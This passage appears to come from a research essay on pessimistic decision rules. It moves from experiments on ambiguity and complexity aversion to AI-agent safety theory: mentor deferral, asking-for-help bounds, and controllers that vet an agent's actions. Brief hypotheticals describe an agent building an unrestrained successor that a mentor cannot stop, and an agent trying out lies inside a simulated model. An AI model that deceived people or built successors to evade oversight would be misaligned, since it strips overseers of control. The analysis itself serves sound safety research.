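| Two-bag draw over unknown bag | 71% | 73% |

An expected utility maximiser would be indifferent between the known bets, and so would Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent. Most students were not indifferent, which suggests they disliked the extra steps. Extra bags mattered less, since adding a third bag in the second wave made no clear difference.

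The second wave also gives the clearest evidence of a separate dislike of unknown odds. The unknown bag had only two possible contents and the two-bag draw could lead to only two bags, yet 73% preferred the two-bag draw, whose odds were known. Kovářík and colleagues suggest that people may find unknown probabilities more complex than additional bags, but this would make unknown probabilities a kind of complexity, and they wanted to distinguish the two.

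They also tested their theory by raising the top prize from 50 to 100. In their model, people guess their chance of winning a complicated bet, then subtract a fixed amount from its prizes for the trouble. If the losing prize and the deduction are both 5, someone offered a simple bet with a five in eight chance of winning would choose the complicated one only if they guessed their chance of winning it at above 74%. With the larger prize, the threshold falls to 68%, so more people should choose the complicated bet. Under maxmin expected utility, the size of the prize should make no difference.

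The results were weak. In the first wave, the share preferring the unknown bag to the four-bag draw rose from 39% to 45%, which could be due to chance. In the second, the share preferring the known bag to the unknown one rose from 80% to 89%, the opposite of the basic prediction. Kovářík and colleagues can also explain this result, because people may guess more carefully when more is at stake, but a theory that allows the prize to shift choices in either direction is hard to refute.

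A result they cite from Soo Hong Chew and colleagues is more of a problem for worst-case rules. In that experiment, an urn of 100 red and black balls contained either n red balls or 100 − n, and nobody knew which. As n rose from 50, people offered less for a bet on the urn. But when n reached 100, and the balls were either all red or all black, they offered about as much as for an urn known to be half red. An agent that takes both possibilities seriously and assumes the worse one should value this bet least, since every ball might be the wrong colour. People may have offered more for it because it is so easy to picture.

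### Complicated payments without risk

Risk and complexity usually occur together, so Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, compared lotteries with riskless versions of them. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money. In the risky version, people received the contents of a random box. In the riskless version, which he calls a mirror, they received the average amount in the boxes. With $25 in 90 boxes and nothing in the rest, the lottery gives a 90% chance of $25. The mirror pays $22.50 for certain, so valuing it at any other amount is a mistake.

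People usually overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones. They also pay too much to avoid an unlikely loss and too little to avoid a likely one. Oprea found this "fourfold pattern" in both lotteries and mirrors, across 673 participants in several versions of the experiment. In the main version, the pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, was about 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly with mirrors also tended to show them more strongly with lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Among university students playing for five times the money, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

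Complexity seems to have pulled people's answers towards the middle of the scale, which raised some values and lowered others. They valued the mirror with $25 in only ten boxes at more than the $2.50 it was certain to pay. If complexity had made them pessimistic, they would have undervalued every complicated gain, including this one.

Uri Simonsohn and three co-authors think the participants were simply confused. In a post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, Simonsohn reports that 75% of them made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median participant valued mirrors correctly but still showed the usual pattern with lotteries. About 21% of all participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Random answers can also resemble the fourfold pattern. Someone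 who picks numbers at random between $0 and $25 will average $12.50, which is far too much for a 10% chance of $25 and far too little for a 90% chance.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to train people, and that errors fell sharply as they went along. Even among those who made no errors, average values for mirrors differed from the correct amounts in the usual direction, about three-quarters of the deviations were in that direction, and the correlation with lotteries remained. The critics revised their comment in July 2025. According to the abstract that Wu (2025) circulated in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, they now argue that noisy answers could produce the correlation as well.

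Oprea's averages are inconclusive because careless answers would also be skewed. For a 10% chance of $25, nine-tenths of the scale lies above the correct value, so random answers would usually be too high. A choice between two options is a better test, since random answers would then tend towards an even split. Two experiments of this kind had conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated mirrors and lotteries almost identically, while Simonsohn cites one by George Wu in which the differences were large.

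The disagreement is also partly about terminology. Oprea counts the shortcuts people take to avoid a difficult valuation as an effect of complexity, while Simonsohn calls them measurement error. Under either description, the shortcuts are not a considered judgment that complicated things turn out badly.

### Aversion or noise

Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, measure the complexity of a choice by how often people get it wrong. They offered 1,148 people a possible $10 bonus for identifying the lottery with the highest average payout. They used the answers to 2,220 problems to build an index that predicts the error rate from features such as the number of outcomes, the size of the payouts and the presence of losses.

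The most important feature is "excess dissimilarity", which is the average gap between two lotteries' outcomes, lined up from worst to best, minus the difference in their expected values. An 80% chance of $20 and a 70% chance of $21 have an excess dissimilarity of about 1.4, so they are easy to compare. Replacing the second lottery with a 21% chance of $70 leaves its expected value unchanged but raises the excess dissimilarity to about 21. Under the hopeful forecast, the excess dissimilarity is 4 between the old treatment and the substitute, and 16 between the old treatment and the organism. The organism has a much larger advantage over the old treatment than the substitute does, but the trade-off is harder to see because the organism's bad season is so much worse.

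Enke and Shubatt then tested the index on about a million choices in nearly 11,000 other problems. From the simplest problems to the most complex, the share of people who changed their answer when a problem was repeated rose by 35 percentage points, and the share of choices that went to the option with the lower expected value rose by 39 points. The index explained 36% of the variation in how often people departed from the predictions of a standard behavioural model, compared with 20% for the gap in value between the options, which is the main source of errors in most models.

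Noise in people's choices can look like pessimism about complex options. Suppose people pick the better option 90% of the time in simple problems and 60% of the time in complex ones. If a lottery is worth more than a sure payment, making the lottery more complex reduces its share of choices from 90% to 60%, and people seem to dislike complexity. If the lottery is worth less, its share rises from 10% to 40%, and people seem to like complexity.

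Enke and Shubatt found that when people chose between a lottery and a sure payment, they chose complex lotteries less often than simple ones if the lotteries were good value, and more often if they were poor value. This noise in people's choices also distorted estimates of risk aversion. People appeared averse to risk when the lottery was the better option and slightly risk-seeking when it was the worse one. Since most laboratory studies use lotteries worth at least as much as the sure payment, Enke and Shubatt suspect that those studies overstate people's caution about small stakes.

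They do not rule out a true aversion, and their results are compatible with the 7.4% that Oberholzer and colleagues found. Their index mainly captures difficult trade-offs, while Oberholzer and colleagues changed only the number of outcomes and let people skip the longer list. Together, the experiments suggest that complexity mainly adds noise and that people sometimes also avoid the work. Bossaerts reaches a compatible conclusion in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, based on two decades of research: when problems are too hard to solve fully, people neither follow rational decision theory nor simply avoid them.

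### After meeting the unforeseen

Except in the experiments with unknown bags and urns, people were told every possible outcome and its probability. Friederike Mengel, Elias Tsakas and Alexander Vostroknutov tested whether facing lotteries with undisclosed outcomes changes how people treat ordinary risks afterwards. Their subjects chose 32 times between a sure payment and a lottery. In the first 16 rounds, one group knew the outcomes and the odds, another knew only the outcomes, and a third had incomplete information about both. In the last 16 rounds, everyone faced the same fully described lotteries, and the third group chose high-variance lotteries less often than the other two.

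Wenjun Ma and Burkhard Schipper later ran a similar experiment and found no significant effect. Their subjects made ordinary choices before and after a middle phase, in which some faced lotteries with undisclosed outcomes and others faced standard lotteries or lotteries with unknown odds. Ma and Schipper could therefore compare each person's choices before and after the exposure, as well as compare the groups. The effect may be small, or it may depend on details of the first experiment.

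Even if the effect is real, it would be an odd basis for a decision rule. The later lotteries had no hidden outcomes, so an earlier surprise gave people no reason to value them less. Neither experiment measured what people think an undescribed outcome is worth, which is the number the authorities need for their catch-all.

### Whether these reactions justify pessimism

Oberholzer and colleagues' matched lotteries were worth the same on average, so people who avoided the complicated ones gained only an easier decision. That can be sensible when the average bonus is about £1, as in their second experiment, but authorities deciding on a region's harvest have the resources to study a longer table of outcomes or hire someone to do it.

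Outside the laboratory, people may have learned that complexity hides bad terms. A customer can reasonably suspect that a bank wrote twelve pages of conditions for a savings product for its own benefit. The authorities could likewise be suspicious of a complicated contract from the firm that sells the organism. But this suspicion does not extend to the organism's effects on the ecosystem, because nobody designed the ecosystem to conceal its faults. Experiments with matched lotteries cannot show whether complicated options in the world tend to be worse than they look, because the experimenters made sure that the complicated lotteries were not.

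The authorities have a better reason for caution if they know that their estimates for complicated options are noisy. They should then move those estimates towards what they would have expected before doing the calculation. Some of the theories that Oprea discusses explain the fourfold pattern in this way. Suppose past releases of pest-control organisms were worth 40 on average, and the authorities give that record as much weight as their own estimate of 68 for the organism. The organism is then worth 54, slightly less than the well-tested substitute's 56, so they should choose the substitute. This choice doesn't depend on assuming the worst, and the same correction would have raised an estimate of 10 to 25.

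## What pessimistic agents do in unfamiliar situations

A pessimistic agent with a large enough set of models can find something wrong with every option, including the familiar ones. It may then be unable to choose, or it may keep choosing a familiar option without finding out whether another is better.

### When every act could end in disaster

Suppose the authorities assign 94% probability to the hopeful forecast and divide the rest among three models. Each matches the hopeful forecast except that one treatment fails completely: the organism eats the crop (3%), the substitute poisons the soil (2%), or the pest becomes resistant to the old treatment (1%).

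| β | Model added to the set | Act A: old treatment | Act B: tested substitute | Act C: novel organism | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Hopeful forecast | 40 | 56 | 68 | Organism |
| 0.95 | Organism fails | 40 | 56 | 0 | Substitute |
| 0.98 | Substitute fails | 40 | 0 | 0 | Old treatment |
| 0.995 | Old treatment fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Raising β makes the authorities more careful until the last row, where all three treatments score 0 and the rule no longer distinguishes a 1% danger from a 3% one. An agent that averaged over the four models would still rank the treatments clearly, scoring the organism at about 66, the substitute at 55 and the old treatment at 40.

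*Safety cases for Pessimism* concedes that an agent can't act if the Adversary has a plausible story of disaster for every action, but describes too much pessimism as a graceful failure. That description is fair for a chatbot that declines to answer, but less reassuring for authorities facing a crop pest, because doing nothing also has a worst case.

The infra-Bayesian rule is less prone to paralysis because it averages the worst cases of its hypotheses. If the authorities give 6% of their belief to a single hypothesis under which any treatment might fail completely, that hypothesis contributes 0 to every score. The organism gets 63.9, the substitute 52.6 and the old treatment 37.6, so the ranking is the same as under the hopeful forecast alone, but this also means that such a hypothesis gives no protection.

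### Options that nobody tries

Suppose a farmer chooses each season between an old treatment, which reliably yields 40, and a new spray. The farmer gives 70% belief to a model in which the spray always yields 60, and 30% to one in which it always yields 20. If the farmer's set includes both models, the spray has a pessimistic value of 20, so the farmer uses the old treatment and harvests 40. Both models predicted that harvest, so the farmer's beliefs don't change and the farmer makes the same choice every season. If the spray in fact yields 60, the farmer loses 1,000 in harvests over fifty seasons. Trying the spray once would have shown which model was right and lowered that season's harvest by at most 20.

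Planning ahead doesn't help, because a trial pays off only under the good model and the farmer judges it by the bad one, where it costs 20 and leads straight back to the old treatment. Expected utility maximisers can also get stuck if they think exploring is too expensive, but only if their beliefs are much gloomier. Over fifty seasons, an expected utility maximiser would try the spray if it gave the good model a probability above about 2%.

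In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a harder version of this problem, in which a single mistake can cause an arbitrarily large loss. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a new situation. It can abstain, which earns 0 and teaches it nothing, or commit to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

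Some caution is provably necessary. An agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if remote situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Caution also has provable limits. Suppose every situation lies at a distance of T from the familiar one, and committing might either always earn 1 or always lose about L × T. No agent can avoid a loss in both cases, because one that never commits forgoes T in the first case and one that commits even once loses about L × T in the second.

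The algorithm sets a boundary at a distance of ln T, where T is the number of rounds. This is about 7 units for a thousand rounds and 14 for a million. Beyond the boundary, it always abstains. Inside, it commits unless its results in similar situations already show that committing does harm. It can risk committing in untested situations nearby because the reward can fall by only L per unit of distance. If n numbers describe a situation, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), plus a term for the situations beyond the boundary.

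The algorithm has to know L in advance, and the situations have to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The authorities could perhaps meet these conditions for the substitute by starting on farms like the trial farm and moving on to less similar farms, but they could hardly meet them for an organism that spreads, because one release changes the situation on every farm afterwards.

### Changing plans and refusing free information

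Even free evidence can cause trouble if the agent updates each model in its set separately. Suppose Ellsberg's single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and the agent knows that there are at least 15 black and 15 yellow. A winning bet on the color of a ball drawn from the urn is worth 100. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mix, so maxmin expected utility values it at 66.7. A bet on "red or yellow" could win with a probability as low as 1/2, so it is valued at only 50, and the agent bets on "black or yellow".

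Someone then looks at the ball, announces that it isn't yellow, and offers the agent the chance to switch. Depending on the mix, the probability that the ball is black is now between 0.33 and 0.6, and the probability that it is red is between 0.4 and 0.67. The lowest values are 33 for black and 40 for red, so the agent switches. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won. The agent could therefore have predicted that it would abandon its bet in the only case where the choice matters.

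An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid information. If it learns whether the ball is yellow, it will end up with the bet it now values at 50 instead of the one it now values at 66.7, so it would pay up to 16.7 not to find out. An expected utility maximiser never pays to avoid free information in a case like this, because it expects to choose at least as well with the information as without it. Authorities that followed the pessimistic rule could turn down a free field survey because they disapprove in advance of what they would do with the results. Cohen and Hutter's agent recomputes its best policy before every step, so nothing in its design rules out such reversals.

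One repair is to make a plan at the start and keep to it. The agent then has to keep its bet on black even when red looks better. Infra-Bayesian agents have a principled way of doing this: when they update, they keep track of the expected payoff under each distribution from the branches that did not happen. Here, a mix with few black balls has many yellow ones, so the yellow branch adds more to its expected payoff. Counting that payoff keeps "black or yellow" at 66.7 and "red or yellow" at 50.

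Another repair is to enlarge the set until the conflict disappears. The agent combines every probability of yellow it considers possible, from 1/6 to 1/2, with every probability of red among the remaining balls, from 0.4 to 0.67. Economists call such a set rectangular. "Black or yellow" is now worth only 44.4 and "red or yellow" is still worth 50, so the agent bets on "red or yellow" from the beginning and has no reason to switch. But the larger set includes distributions in which more than half the balls are red, so the repair works by discarding the agent's knowledge that exactly a third are red.

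The agent can also discard models as it updates, keeping only those that support its original plan. If it keeps the mixes with at least 30 black balls, the lowest value of black is 50 and that of red is 40, so it stays with black. But its beliefs after the announcement then depend on the bet it already held, which is odd for beliefs. All three repairs have drawbacks, and which is best probably depends on whether the agent can trust itself to carry out a plan.

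### Handing the choice to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter address paralysis and failure to learn by giving the agent a mentor. The mentor chooses the action whenever every policy has a pessimistic value of 0. Otherwise, the agent decides partly at random whether to ask. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, each with the probability the agent assigns to it, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. It then adds a random positive number to its own pessimistic value. If the mentor's reward is still higher than this total, the mentor chooses the next action.

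The farmer with the new spray shows how this works. Suppose an adviser tosses a coin each season to choose between the treatments, the farmer knows this, and the random number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. With utilities divided by 100, the old treatment has a pessimistic value of 0.4. If the farmer draws the good model, the adviser's policy is worth 0.5, which is high enough only when the random number is below 0.1. That happens 5% of the time. If the farmer draws the bad model, the adviser's policy is worth 0.3 and the farmer doesn't ask. Since the good model has 70% of the belief, the farmer asks in 3.5% of seasons, and the adviser uses the spray in half of those. The first trial therefore takes about 57 seasons on average. It settles the question for good, but only a patient farmer would call this a solution. (A random number that was usually small would bring the trial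 forward.)

The proof that the agent comes to match its mentor is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy kept looking better than the agent's by some fixed amount. The agent would then keep asking the mentor and seeing how the mentor's policy turns out. It would give less and less weight to models that predict this wrongly, so eventually every model in the set would predict it almost correctly. The pessimistic value of the mentor's policy would then be close to its true value. Since the agent follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value, it must already be doing about as well as the mentor, which contradicts the assumption. The probability of asking then falls to zero, because the agent asks only when the mentor seems to offer more.

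This argument requires the true world-model and the mentor's actual policy to be among the agent's models. It also gives no timetable. Cohen wrote in the 2020 forum post that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and that it was unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust; it might defer forever.

Cohen and Hutter still expect the agent to outperform a human mentor in practice, on informal grounds. They hesitantly suggest that people "very often" fail to notice patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real. An agent with a β of 0.99 could exploit many of those patterns.

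The earlier coin-flip example shows that matching a mentor's performance is different from copying the mentor. With a reward of 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails, the mentor averages 0.75. The agent's policies are deterministic, and in the long run its discounted average must be close to 0.75 or higher from every point onwards. Alternating between tails and heads isn't good enough, so the agent ends up favouring heads. With a γ of 0.9, an agent about to play tails, heads, tails and so on can expect only 0.737, because the smaller reward comes first.

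Cohen and Hutter prove that as β, the agent's degree of pessimism, approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action its mentor would never take goes to zero, as long as its models can recognise such actions. This doesn't rule out a series of actions that the mentor would take individually but never together. For example, if the mentor sometimes plays heads, the result doesn't prevent the agent from playing heads every time. A mentor who would sometimes release an organism on one farm, but never on every farm in the same year, may need a stronger guarantee that also covers patterns of actions.

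### Why guaranteed optimality is dangerous

Trying to outperform a mentor, rather than just match one, can be fatal to an agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that are certain to become optimal in any world with computable probabilities. They prove that if the true world never offers near-maximum reward indefinitely, every event will either happen or become inaccessible to such an agent. Since the agent's own destruction is one such event, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

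However long an agent has avoided some sequence of actions, its experience is consistent with a world in which that sequence leads to a much larger reward. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in that world too has to try the sequence, and try it again whenever the opportunity recurs, in case the world has changed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 95% chance of being destroyed within 300 attempts. A reliably optimal agent eventually causes every event that stays within its reach, while a sufficiently pessimistic one is probably never the first to cause a given event.

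"Optimal" here also means only that the agent does as well as possible from its current situation, so even an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and is more likely to ask the mentor when it expects to learn more. Mentee is guaranteed only to eventually do at least as well as the mentor. In a simple simulated world where some mistakes were permanent and the mentor was weak, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

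### Theorems about asking for help

More recent theorems give rates that show how much help an agent needs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of surviving all T rounds. It never sees the payoffs and learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

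Local generalisation is the assumption that reusing the mentor's answer from a similar situation causes a loss of at most L times the distance between the two situations. Even under this assumption, any agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, L is 1, and there are 10,000 sections. A wrong action lowers the chance of surviving that round by at most 1 in 20,000, and by 1 in 40,000 on average. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions still has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Its chance of surviving every round is about 1 in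 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues define "simple enough" using standard measures of learning difficulty, and one version of their result also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in a few places. Their algorithm follows the best policy it has learned so far, but asks for help when the situation is far from any in which the mentor recommended the action that policy would take. If n numbers describe a situation, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over a run of T rounds shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The share of rounds in which it asks for help also goes to zero as T grows.

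Survival alone is a low standard, because an agent could survive by achieving very little. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore add rewards. They start from their "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. A mentor who knows the answer can tell the agent. They compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that enters a trap is fully penalized, which it would not be under Cohen, Catt and Hutter's definition of optimality.

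With local generalisation and a learnable policy class, the agent's shortfall in reward and the number of questions it asks both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such result for a world with infinitely many states, permanent mistakes and no resets.

The exponent is a serious limitation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps require about 32,000 questions when n is 1, but about 530,000 when n is 10, which is more than half the steps. Halving the rate of questions takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about four million times as many when n is 10. The agent must also judge distances between situations perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is an open problem. An ecologist would have the same difficulty deciding whether two valleys are alike in the ways that matter to an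 organism.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that maximises ordinary expected reward with a prior that allows for rewards as low as −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is simpler than using a set of models, and it needs no measure of distance. Once the agent has learned to expect rewards near 1, trying something new can raise its reward only slightly but might lower it a great deal. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. If L is 9,999, a 1 in 5,000 chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger this. Mentors also take over at random moments so that the agent can learn from them. The probability that such a period starts is about 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

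The agent's shortfall against its best mentor grows slightly faster than T^(2/3). The expected number of handovers for safety has a fixed limit, however long the agent runs:

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

Here w is the initial weight of the true world-model. The limit is fixed but can be large. With the same L, γ = 0.9 and w = 1%, it is about 460,000 steps.

Guaranteeing that the agent's own policy is never the first to cause an event requires doubling L for each extra bit in the event's description, much as the precedent theorem requires halving 1 − β. The limit on handovers then doubles as well, so guarding against more complex events may take more handovers. The limit is an upper bound, though, and the true number may be far lower.

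Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee improves on the precedent theorem because the size of L does not depend on how complex the world is, and because the protection can continue after the event first occurs. If L is 1,000 times larger than it needs to be to protect against the first occurrence, the agent cannot cause the event on its own until the event has happened 36 times under a mentor.

Like its predecessor, however, the agent avoids good unprecedented events along with bad ones. It won't be the first to cause an event that amounts to performing better than any mentor can. It might also build a successor that lacks the same restraint, and a mentor who took over afterwards could be unable to stop that successor.

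| Work | Source of safety | Growth of the shortfall | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | One mentor | Average goes to zero, no rate | Probability goes to zero, no rate |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | One mentor and a measure of similarity | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | One or more mentors | Just above T^(2/3) | Fixed limit for safety, about T^(2/3) for learning |
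| Liaw and Plaut | The option to abstain | About T^((n+1)/(n+2)), plus remote situations | None |

Every approach in the table depends on something outside the agent that is already safe. The three that use mentors are only as good as the mentor, and the authorities may have no mentor to consult because nobody has released this organism before.

### Evidence from learning systems

Most of these agents are too slow to run, so evidence about pessimism in practice comes from simpler programs. In 1994 Matthias Heger described a learning method that maximises the worst return an action could lead to. According to Cohen and Hutter, Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that pessimism this extreme did more harm than good. This is unsurprising, because such a program treats every possible accident as certain, however unlikely. Gaskett's milder alternative was to plan as if, at each later step, there were some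 probability of taking the worst available action instead of the best. A robot planning this way would keep back from a ledge but still cross an open floor.

*Inverse Reward Design*, published by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors in 2017, dealt with terrain absent from training. Rohin Shah explains in a comment on Cohen's post that the method only makes the agent uncertain about the reward for crossing lava it has never seen. The expected reward is still 0, so the agent needs risk-averse planning to avoid the lava. If crossing could give a reward of −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, and going around gives −2, an agent that maximises expected reward crosses, while one that maximises worst-case reward goes around. Recognising that something is unfamiliar makes an agent careful only if its decision rule penalises uncertainty.

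The same reasoning applies when a program learns what people want from their ratings. Several reward models trained on the same ratings tend to agree about ordinary answers and disagree about strange ones. If three of them give an ordinary answer 7, 7 and 6 and a strange one 10, 9 and 2, the strange answer has a higher average but a much lower minimum. Ebtekar and Cohen cite Thomas Coste and colleagues, who maximise the lowest score among several reward models, and Xu and colleagues (2025), who train pessimism into neural networks.

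Pessimism should do the least harm when a program has to learn from a fixed set of records and can't experiment. Suppose the records include 400 seasons of the old treatment, with an average harvest of 40, and four seasons each of twenty rarely used sprays, all with a true average of 35. If harvests vary from season to season with a standard deviation of 20, the best-looking spray will typically have a recorded average of about 54. A program that goes by recorded averages will recommend that spray. A program that first subtracts two standard errors from each average, which means 2 for the old treatment and 20 for a spray, compares 38 with about 34 and keeps the old treatment. Unlike the farmer, who could have tried the new spray, this program gives up no chance to learn by being cautious.

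### Reducing the cost of pessimism

One way to avoid paralysis is to fit the data more closely. The Adversary in *Safety cases for Pessimism* has to be consistent with past observations, so people can rule out unreasonable fears by adding records of actions that turned out well.

Suppose the Adversary may use any model that makes the observations at least a hundredth as likely as the best model does. A model that gives the substitute a 50% chance of ruining the crop each season is excluded after seven harmless seasons, because 0.5^7 is less than 1/100. A model with a 1% chance of ruin remains allowed for 458 harmless seasons, but it lowers the substitute's value less. Experience with the substitute doesn't exclude a model in which the first release of the organism ends in disaster. The agent can therefore use what people have tried, but it remains wary of what they haven't.

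The agent trains inside the Adversary's model. For instance, it can try a new kind of lie there and learn that the lie earns the lowest reward before it has the chance to tell one to a person. When the real opportunity comes, the situation is no longer new. This helps only if the Adversary finds the model in which the lie is punished.

Designers sometimes don't need a separate adversary. In the guarded diamond puzzle, they could train the reporting program with a small penalty for saying that the diamond is still there. The program would still have to match its training data, which often show the diamond in place, but where plausible models disagree, the penalty would tip it towards reporting a theft.

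A more direct way to limit pessimism is to apply it only to chosen questions. An agent could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, but use probabilities for far-fetched questions, such as whether God objects to some ordinary activity. *SafeCommit* (2026) takes a similar approach with AI agents that use outside tools. A controller checks each action the agent proposes against every world that remains plausible, and allows it only if it is safe in all of them. If the controller can't approve any action, it looks for a test that uses few resources, has few side effects and would narrow down the possibilities. If that fails, it falls back on a default.

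The controller can treat two worlds as one if the same actions are safe in both. This removes a problem with choosing models by their share of belief, where splitting one model into 80 near-copies could change the decision. The copies count as one model here because the same actions are safe in all of them.

Selective pessimism changes the pest decision. Under the models M1, M2 and M3 from earlier, a fully pessimistic authority kept the old treatment because a run of bad seasons could reduce the substitute's value to 34. But farmers can recover from a bad harvest. Suppose the authority assumes the worst only about permanent damage, and the organism kills the region's bees in at least one plausible model, while neither of the other two treatments does comparable damage in any plausible model. The authority then rules out the organism and compares the remaining treatments by their averages,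 which are 53.1 for the substitute and 40 for the old treatment. It chooses the substitute and gains about 13 points on average over the fully pessimistic choice.

But someone has to choose the questions, and the precedent theorem was attractive largely because designers did not have to say what they were afraid of. If nobody thinks to ask whether the substitute kills earthworms, the authorities will make no particular assumption about its effect on them.
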